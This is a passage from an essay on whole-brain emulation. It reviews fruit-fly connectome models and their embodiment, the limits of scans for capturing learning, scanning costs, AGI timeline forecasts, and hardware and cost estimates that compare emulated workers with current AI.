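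The brain's methods might look better if text were scarce, and the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, is a reasonable place to check. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that entrants in the standard tracks may train on less than 10 million or less than 100 million words. *Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising gains in earlier years came from changes to the network's architecture and to what it learns to predict. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller track, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and adjusts which words it hides as training goes on. So ordinary engineering has done well even when limited to roughly as much text as a child gets. However, the rules limit words but not computation, so an entrant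 can use far more computation on each sentence than a contest modelled fully on childhood would allow.

The case for going back to the brain rests largely on efficiency. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* recommends turning the genomic bottleneck into a training method, and estimates that a live conversation with a model like ChatGPT uses at least 100 times as much power as a human brain. Neurons in the cortex fire only about once every ten seconds, and up to 90% of their pulses fail to release any chemical signal at the synapse. Brains work despite this noise, whereas a digital computer uses a lot of energy to make sure it never mistakes a 0 for a 1. An emulation running on a digital computer would not save that energy, because the computer would still need reliable arithmetic to simulate unreliable synapses.

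### Borrowing a constraint without copying a person

The Cambridge group took one fact about brains, that long connections use a lot of resources, and turned it into a term in an equation. Researchers can adjust the term's strength, γ, or set it to zero if the term does not help. None of these experiments copied an individual mind. An emulation would come with all of the brain's constraints, at the strengths that evolved.

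Even the experiment based on a real brain did not depend on a faithful copy. Shakiba and colleagues shuffled the starting weights so that they no longer matched the positions of the neurons they came from, and accuracy did not change significantly. Performance fell when they redrew the individual weights at random, so something in the mouse's pattern mattered, but not which neuron had which part of it. The wiring rules in the human genome are also mostly the same in everyone, so an engineer who wanted to use them would not need the memories and habits that make a scan a copy of a particular person. The limited evidence that constraints help therefore favours brain-inspired AI over emulation.

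Borrowing from the brain, unlike copying it, requires finding out which of its features matter. This may be hard even with a complete map. As the essay on the brain's exclusive rights points out, every connection and weight in ChatGPT can be inspected, but that has not led to any immediate or deep understanding of how it works. Adding every biological detail takes a lot of resources. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who builds brain-inspired networks at Newcastle University, told Quanta that researchers need to find a "sweet spot" where the detail is useful.

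Hanson's 1994 argument still has some force here. Even if nobody can work out why people learn from so little data, a good enough emulation would learn the same way, provided it included plasticity. It might therefore be valuable for work with very little training data.

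## 2024 to 2026: what working brain models have shown

Copying a person's mind, including how she learns, would require what Hanson called "good enough" models of the brain's small units. Nobody could test that premise on anything like a whole brain in 1994, when the worm *C. elegans* was the only animal with a nearly complete wiring map. Since 2024, researchers have been able to test it on the fruit fly.

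The first step was a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the connectome of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons in images that another group had already taken, and fly laboratories, two central teams and volunteers corrected the tracing. Other software predicted which chemical each neuron releases, which gives a fair idea of whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

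### One rule for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They used the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, one of the simplest that biologists take seriously. It has a voltage *v* that rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming pulses push the voltage up or down, and if it reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. In between,

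dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here *g* is the combined input from recent pulses, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage leaks back towards V_rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, *g* in each neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, rising if the sender is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a pulse at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

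Every neuron in the model follows the same equations with the same constants. Shiu and colleagues took the constants from earlier work, except for the 0.275 millivolts, the only number they were free to choose. They did not train the model. Its neurons therefore differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

In the first test, the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to eat. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

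The model also correctly predicted some unexpected results. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to cancel the effect of a strong sugar taste. When Shiu and colleagues then used light to switch on the same neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to reach for weak sugar water but still reached for strong sugar water.

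Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model also predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, although one would expect both to from the synapse counts alone. This is apparently because the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. Recordings from living flies confirmed the difference, but nobody had yet tested the explanation.

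### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were right. The largest group of predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make the fly extend its proboscis.

| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
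| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. However, only 14 of them affect the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92, or 87%. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of those 14, with only one false positive. Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84% when the screen is left out.

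The 91% is the share of tested predictions that proved correct, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. It does not measure how closely a simulated fly's behaviour resembles a real one's. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the model. The rest did not fire, because neurons in the model fire only when stimulated.

In March 2026, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his start-up, Eon Systems, had connected the model to a simulated body and that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". He did not explain how anyone had measured this, but he credited Shiu's neuron model, and the number matches the result for that model, which had no body. A version of the launch text in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* instead gives 95%, which matches the screen of 106 cell types, and attributes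 it to the earlier model without a body. Neither number seems to come from a test of the fly in the video.

### Giving the model a body

In that video, a fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company combined Shiu's model with a model of the fly's visual system and with NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Researchers had already published all three, and Shiu was on the team that combined them.

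The program runs in a loop. When a leg touches sugar or dust lands on an antenna, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses in the next loop.

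A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons. Eon Systems used a handful and admits that the strength of each one's effect on the body was "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". Controllers in the body, already trained to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. The visual system, prominent in the video, hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published about two weeks after the video, argues that a script could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Even so, scrambling the connectome's wiring would probably stop the fly from eating, since it stopped MN9 from firing in Shiu's experiment. But the connectome only has to choose among a few actions that the body can already perform, which is too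 easy a task to show that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Andregg replied to such criticism that uploading comes in degrees. The critique points out that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024.

In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements. The 2024 map stops at the neck, so it omits these neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the result of this ten-year project as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Modellers can now follow signals from the eyes to the motor neurons and could replace some of Eon's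 hand-made links with real wiring, but they would still need to know how each motor neuron moves its muscle.

In 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans* with far fewer neurons but more detail in each. It covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and gives each one a realistic shape and a voltage that varies across the cell. Researchers fitted the model to recordings from living worms and connected it to a soft simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. Either a crude model of a whole brain or a detailed model of part of one can therefore produce recognisable behaviour, at least when the behaviour is simple and the animal is small.

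### Why a scan cannot show how a brain learns

Andregg acknowledged that his fly cannot form long-term memories, because the neuron model has no rules for plasticity. The same sugar signal has the same effect no matter how often the fly receives it. Shiu's model covers only the fastest of the changes that happen in a brain.

| Timescale | What changes | What one scan of a dead brain shows |
|---|---|---|
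| Milliseconds | Voltages and firing | The paths that signals can take, but not the signals |
| Seconds | Brief strengthening or weakening of synapses | Almost nothing |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength | The size of each synapse at death |
| Days to weeks | Growth and loss of synapses | The synapses present at death |

A learning rule describes how the strength *w* of a synapse changes:

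change in w = F(w, activity of the two neurons, chemical signals nearby)

A scan gives *w* at one moment. To work out F, researchers need to know *w* before and after some experience, and what the neurons did in between. A medium-sized synapse might have been half as strong the day before and still growing, or twice as strong and shrinking. The scan destroys the brain, so researchers can't measure *w* again.

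One well-known rule depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger by roughly

A × e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the gap between the two pulses. If the order is reversed, the synapse gets weaker. Two brains with different values of A and τ could contain identical synapses on the day of the scan and then learn at different speeds. Other synapses may not change at all unless a chemical such as dopamine arrives at the right time, and a map of the wiring does not record whether it did.

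Researchers can get round this by studying plasticity in living animals and applying the results to the scanned brain. If all synapses of one type follow the same rule, as Hanson's plan assumes, researchers need to discover each rule only once. They have made some progress in fish. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study, led by Columbia University, that combined the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to model how the circuit learns to predict sensations. They call the model the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, though it covers only one circuit in the fish's brain.

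People may also differ in their learning rules. An emulation that used average rules would start with the scanned person's memories but might form new ones differently than that person would.

No one has shown that a fly model keeps what a particular fly had learnt, either. Shiu's tests covered feeding and grooming, which are largely innate and so depend on wiring that most flies share. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the 2024 map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses were nearly always present in both. But the most common cell type in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. Shiu's tests therefore support modelling a generic fly. Someone who hopes to survive as an emulation would want a different experiment, in which researchers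 train a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain and check whether the model avoids the smell too.

### Which details an emulation can drop

Hanson's premise has held up better than many biologists might have expected. He thought modellers would need a rule for each type of unit. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint of the male fly map, lists 11,691 types of neuron, but Shiu and colleagues used the same rule for every neuron and still predicted much of what happens when a fly tastes sugar. For that purpose, modellers can apparently leave out the shapes of neurons and the differences between their receptors.

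The model's failures suggest which biological details a brain model has to keep. In living flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, perhaps because Phantom silences a second inhibitory neuron that holds back the circuit. The model didn't predict this because its neurons are silent at rest, so Phantom has nothing to silence. It also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, small proteins that can drift to neurons it has no synapse with. When they blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as though Usnea had gone silent.

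Neuropeptides are consistent with Hanson's claim that units respond only to their immediate surroundings, because a drifting molecule must reach a neuron to affect it. But those surroundings include drifting chemicals as well as synapses. A model would need data on which neurons release each chemical, how far it spreads and which neurons have receptors for it. Standard electron-microscope scans show little of this. Shiu and colleagues note that in *C. elegans*, the wiring alone does not predict well how activity spreads between neurons.

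Commenters on the critique of Eon disagreed about how much such omissions matter. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after developers delete connections or round off the weights, and argued that brains evolved to cope with noise, so crude models of them should work too. Another replied that rounding errors are mostly independent of one another, while a missing signalling pathway can push the whole brain in the same direction. If each of a neuron's 1,000 equal inputs is wrong by about 10%, independent errors mostly cancel and leave the total wrong by about 0.3%, but if every input is 10% too strong, the total is too. The second commenter gave the example of LSD, which alters a person's whole experience at a dose of about a tenth of a milligram. The first answered that LSD also has visible effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so modellers could catch that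 kind of error early.

That seems right for errors that show up within minutes in a dish. It is less reassuring about the rules for learning, where a small shared error could take years to become obvious.

Hanson expected engineers to begin with far too much detail and then simplify by trial and error. Fly modellers have mostly started with almost no detail. This takes fewer resources, but when a prediction fails, any of the many missing details could be the cause. For small animals, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend something closer to Hanson's order. Researchers would collect data on the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same individuals, then find out which of these a faithful model needs.

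### Progress in five species

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that the main shortage is data. Computing power is a smaller problem, at least for small brains. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no convincing emulation of the worm.

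| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | about 300 | About ten whole worms | About half | Basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain, slowly | Single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole male and female brains | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, for feeding and grooming |
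| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About 1 mm³, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Rough whole-brain tests with guessed wiring |

Recording lags behind mapping because it requires a living animal. The method that captures the most neurons makes active cells glow and films them, often at 1 to 30 frames per second, which is too slow to see individual pulses in many neurons. It also usually requires the animal to keep its head still. Researchers have recorded half of a worm's neurons when they stopped it from moving, but less than a third when it could crawl freely.

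According to Schons, the best optical systems film a million cells about 20 times a second. Recording a whole mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements each second, 700 times as many as those systems produce. Recording a human brain at the same rate would produce about 17 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

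Watching neurons is often not enough to set a model's parameters. If two neurons always fire together, one might excite the other, or a third might excite both. To tell which, researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes. The most useful data would combine such experiments with the wiring of the same animal, but very little of it exists. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain. Schons puts the cost of such paired zebrafish data at more than $10 million since 2019.

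The plan for mammals is to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then use scans to infer how mouse and human neurons behave. Schons calls this speculative. Emulating a human brain depends on this inference because no one can record the activity of a whole living human brain, though a dead one can be scanned for as long as necessary.

### What a scan costs

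Scanning has become much cheaper. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, so correcting the software's mistakes alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that to make a complete map for a billion dollars, the total cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

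In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces the proofreading about eightyfold. If it did as well on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million.

Two other techniques could help. In expansion microscopy, technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also stain specific proteins, which would supply some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss. In the other, the non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can match pieces of the same cell by colour. Schons thinks these advances together could bring a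 mouse map down to about $100 million and five years, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

A human brain is about a thousand times larger. Schons estimates by simple extrapolation that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Storing the images would take one to three zettabytes, around a million times the space needed for the wiring data that software would extract from them.

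The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish larva within three to eight years. If one of those succeeds, Schons optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than his extrapolated cost for the human brain map alone, so he must be counting on scanning to get cheaper still. He allows that either emulation could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50, which could push the first human emulation into the 2090s.

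Schons doubts that AI will shorten this schedule as much as one might hope, because much of the work involves handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. This is a good reason to expect scanning to be slow. It applies less to proofreading, which AI has already made much faster, or to working out what neurons do from their structure, because both mostly involve analysing data.

### A brain model without anyone's wiring

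Other researchers are trying to model the human brain without mapping its wiring. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to train an AI model on recordings of people's brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

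The volunteers will watch and listen to everyday scenes, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. One scanner will measure blood oxygen throughout the brain to locate activity to within about a millimetre. Wearable sensors will detect the brain's magnetic fields to time that activity to within about a millisecond. The team will then train the model to predict the recordings and test it on tasks and data it has not seen.

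Neither method can distinguish a single neuron. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped contains about 16,000 neurons, and a scanner with millimetre resolution blends their activity together. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model required to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will reveal finer detail than either recording contains. Many patterns of activity among 16,000 neurons would produce the same blurred signal, so the model would have to infer the right one from regularities it had learnt elsewhere.

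Meta and Neuralink, among others, also released or began building models of this kind in 2026. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a disagreement between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A model might predict activity well without working the way the brain does, which would make it a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms.

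This may not matter to someone who wants a useful model of human brains in general, and nobody has to die to provide the data. Like Hanson's method, this one does not require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought. But it would be a poor way to preserve a person. The average volunteer will provide about 140 hours of recordings, or roughly nine days of waking life, and a memory that never affects the recordings cannot get into the model.

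## 2025 and 2026: what an emulated person would cost beside current AI

Schons's late-2040s date for a human emulation is optimistic, and most forecasts now predict that AI will do nearly all human work before then. An emulated worker would therefore have to compete with that AI from the start, and would probably need far more hardware than the AI.

### The order of arrival

In early 2025 Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting, and published the answers in *Futures with Digital Minds*. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether or not it copies a brain. They asked which kinds of system could be conscious in principle and which kind would be the first digital mind. The table gives the median answers.

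| Kind of system | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| None, because nobody ever creates a digital mind | | 20% |

Respondents thought brain simulation was the best candidate for consciousness, but they thought machine learning was more than three times as likely to produce it first. This was mainly because companies already build machine-learning systems and invest heavily in them, whereas large brain-simulation projects have disappointed. One respondent gave the example of a branch of the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023.

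These answers only partly settle whether emulation or AGI will come first. An AI could do everyone's job without being conscious, and an emulation built decades later might then be the first digital mind. So 15% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that emulation will come before AGI. When Caviola and Saad asked about AGI directly, 89% of respondents thought it unlikely that any digital mind would arrive before it. Some suggested in their comments that emulation could come first only if AI developers agreed to stop working towards AGI.

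Forecast dates for advanced AI have since moved earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

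Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' models had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Because that model was so far off, its current forecasts could also be wrong, in either direction.

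Other AI forecasts are slower. Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. AGI and emulation would therefore arrive at about the same time only if one of the slowest AI forecasts and Schons's optimistic emulation forecast both came true.

AI already does a good deal of skilled work, but it is not yet a complete employee. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, say it is solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate. In January 2026 they thought it was a big deal that AI could collect data, analyse it and write up an academic paper, but by November that task felt almost trivial. However, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI,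 none met its standard for an employee.

AGI could also make emulation arrive sooner. According to the 2026 memo, emulation would take at least six months even with superintelligent help, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning rules. Researchers would also want to emulate a whole mouse brain before cutting up a human one. Emulated people might therefore follow AGI quite quickly, but they would still start work later.

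### From 10^19 operations to 20,000 chips

The memo also estimates what an emulated person would cost to run. It begins with a brain model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as "moderately complex". Each neuron has five connected compartments, and ion channels control the voltage in each one. Each synapse has a limited supply of resources that it uses up and then replenishes. A computer updates all of this 10,000 times per simulated second.

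| | Number in a human brain | Operations per second for each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 3.45 × 10^6 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10^14 | 8.0 × 10^4 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

Synapses account for 98% of the work, so the total is also about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues compare it with Colossus, a cluster that the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In theory, Colossus can do more than 10^20 operations per second, about seven times that total.

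That comparison is too favourable. An H100 reaches its peak speed with circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers. These circuits suit language models, but brain wiring is too sparse and irregular to use them well. According to the memo, the chip's ordinary circuits perform about 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, all of Colossus would be slightly too slow to emulate one person in real time.

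Moving the data is a bigger problem. If the computer reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, it has to move 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) per second. An H100 can read about three terabytes per second from its memory, so reading that much would take nine million chips.

Most of that reading is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire at most a few times per second, so nothing happens at a typical synapse during nearly all of the 10,000 steps. An "event-driven" simulation leaves each synapse alone until a pulse arrives, then uses a single calculation of about 100 operations to work out how the synapse has changed since the last pulse. At one pulse per second, the work for each synapse falls from 80,000 operations per second to 100.

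The neurons still need an update at every step, so the total falls only to about 3.2 × 10^17, a 44-fold saving. The memo reduces this to 25-fold to allow for the extra work of tracking pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that the saving could be several orders of magnitude even when the neurons are updated at every step. That looks too high for a human brain, because the neurons alone need 3.0 × 10^17, which would keep the saving below 50-fold even if the synapses needed no computation.

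The model of Zanichelli and colleagues leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that let a brain form new memories. The memo adds them, which roughly doubles both the computation and the memory. The result is about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second, or 9,000 H100s. (The memo gives 5,000, apparently because it counts the saving from 16-bit arithmetic twice.)

The mistake makes little difference, because memory requires more chips than arithmetic does. The chips have to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, even when no pulse arrives. At about 20 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would take about 44,000 of them.

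The memo's reduced estimate of around 20,000 chips, with a full range of 10,000 to 40,000, depends on the assumption that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses and fit the rest into about two petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after those deletions.

Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the links between chips, rather than raw processing power, are the main hardware bottlenecks in emulating mammal brains. Their example is El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It could hold only one emulated person without any deletions.

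### Forty thousand dollars an hour

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. By the memo's estimate, a senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so an emulated worker running at human speed would cost 200 times as much. If the emulated worker ran at five times human speed, each hour of their work would still cost $8,000.

An emulated person would be even more expensive compared with current AI. The memo assumes that one copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulated person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, each costing $16 to $32 an hour. To write a 2,000-word document, a model produces about 3,000 tokens, which cost a few cents. A person might need four hours, so an emulation running at human speed would cost $160,000 for the same document.

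As with the emulated lawyer, an employer who cares only about cost would divide the AI's hourly cost by q, the fraction of the emulation's hourly work that the AI does in an hour, and compare the result with the emulation's hourly cost. If the AI costs $32 an hour, the emulation is cheaper only if q is below 1/1,250. So the employer would choose the AI even if it took a thousand hours to do what the emulated person did in one.

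These numbers will change. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware would run only 200 copies. But a tenfold increase in the AI's cost would not make the emulation competitive, and q matters more. If the AI cannot do a task at all, q is zero and the comparison favours the emulation at any price, but the employer could then hire a living person for $200 an hour instead.

Chip supply is another difficulty. The memo uses a forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of them together could run about 2,000 emulated people.

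### Why she would not think much faster

This hardware could not run an emulated person hundreds of times faster than her rivals think, though that speed might make her worth more. The computer has to finish one 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation before it starts the next, so to run at N times human speed it must complete each step in 100/N microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes about 345 operations per step, so a chip needs about 11 microseconds per step for its neurons alone.

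| Speed compared with a person | Time available per step | Time left after updating neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 260 | 0.4 microseconds | None |

At five times human speed, the chips have nine microseconds left in each step, after updating the neurons, to process synapses and exchange messages about which neurons have fired. At ten times, they don't have time to finish updating the neurons. The chips could exchange messages less often than every step, since signals take about a millisecond to pass between neighbouring neurons. But even if messages took no time, this cluster could not reach nine times human speed.

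Adding chips would speed up the emulation, because each chip would have fewer neurons to update, but it would also raise the hourly cost. Network delay would eventually limit the speedup. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

Based on the memo's own figures, even five times human speed may be too high. Each time a pulse reaches a synapse, a chip has to fetch and rewrite about 64 bytes. At one pulse per second for every synapse, running at human speed requires moving 11 petabytes per second. The memo's 20,000 chips can in theory move 60 petabytes per second, but by its estimate they would reach only 10% to 30% of that when the data are scattered around memory. That is 6 to 18 petabytes per second, enough for roughly human speed. Deleting half of the synapses would halve the traffic and allow perhaps one to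 three times human speed.

Existing simulations are much slower. Fudan University's rough human-scale model, which used 14,000 chips and simpler neurons, ran at 1/120 of real time. Reaching five times human speed would require a 600-fold speedup.

Hanson's figure of 260 times human speed was for a molecular computer that fitted inside a head a fraction of a millimetre across. Signals would have almost no distance to travel, and the computer had to do only about a thousandth of the memo's operations per second. In a data centre the chips are many metres apart, so at that speed each step would end before a message could make the round trip between them.

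### What would bring the price down

An emulated worker would have to compete with living people and AI. The table shows how much several changes to the estimate would help her compete, assuming she runs at human speed on chips that cost $2 an hour.

| Change | Cost per hour | Compared with a living worker at $200 | Compared with an AI copy at $16 to $32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 200 times as much | Over 1,000 times as much |
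| Keep every synapse | About $80,000 | 400 times as much | Over 2,000 times as much |
| Simple neurons and fixed synapses | About $25,000 | 125 times as much | Several hundred times as much or more |
| 17 years of growth in memory | About $200 | About the same | Still more, since AI gets cheaper too |
| Distil her to 10^15 FLOP/s | $2 to $16 | Much less | The same or less, at 2026 prices |

Simpler neurons would need much less arithmetic, but memory would limit the savings. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a cheaper model that uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the kind in Shiu's fly model. Each takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, compared with about 3,450 for the five-compartment version. With event-driven synapses, a few hundred chips could do all the arithmetic. But the computer would still have to store 170 trillion synapses. Even at about six bytes each, enough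 for only an address and a fixed strength, they would fill a petabyte of memory, which takes 13,000 chips. Such a model might run faster, but even at ten times human speed, an hour of its work would cost about $2,500. Because its synapse strengths are fixed, it also could not learn.

Better chips could eventually make emulated people affordable. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with NEC's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004. In twenty years, computing power rose about 42,400-fold, while memory rose only 540-fold. If memory per dollar keeps growing at the slower rate, an hour of emulation that now costs $40,000 will cost $200 in about 17 years, in the early 2040s. That is a few years before Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation, so the first emulated people might cost no more per hour than living ones.

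Emulations would still cost more than AI, which would run on the same improved chips. AI may even gain more from those chips, since developers can redesign it to suit them, whereas an emulation needs memory, which has improved more slowly.

Brain-like chips have the same problem. Hala Point, a neuromorphic system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these machines to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and more than 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

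Simulating the brain's biology in less detail would reduce the cost most. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a central estimate that a computer would need 10^15 operations per second to do the tasks the brain does. In theory, one H100 can reach that rate at its peak speed, and eight can reach it with their ordinary circuits. An emulated person who needed no more than this would cost $2 to $16 an hour, far less than a living worker and competitive with today's AI.

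Carlsmith's figure, though, is for some program as capable as a brain, and it does not include a method for building one. That program need not be a copy of anyone and might equally be an AI built from scratch.

Distillation is the most plausible way to make an expensive emulation cheap to run. The cost of distilling it depends on what engineers can record while the full emulation runs. If they can divide the emulated brain into regions and train a small network on the activity of each, a short run yields an enormous amount of data. If they can use only what the emulated person says and does, they would need to run the emulation for far longer.

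According to the memo, engineers could probably distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable cost. It is much less clear whether they could distil how her beliefs and memories develop over years. To learn how she changes in a year, they would have to run the full emulation for a subjective year, which would cost about $350 million at $40,000 an hour. Each run would show only one way her life might go, so they would want many runs. They would also be putting a person through those years just to produce training data.

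The distilled network might make a good employee, but under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would no longer reach its answers the way the brain does. It would also inherit habits of thought that evolved under biological limits. Developers who wanted only its labour could remove those habits, along with everything the brain does to run a body. The result would be another AI, trained on data from a human brain.

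### Where human judgement still leads

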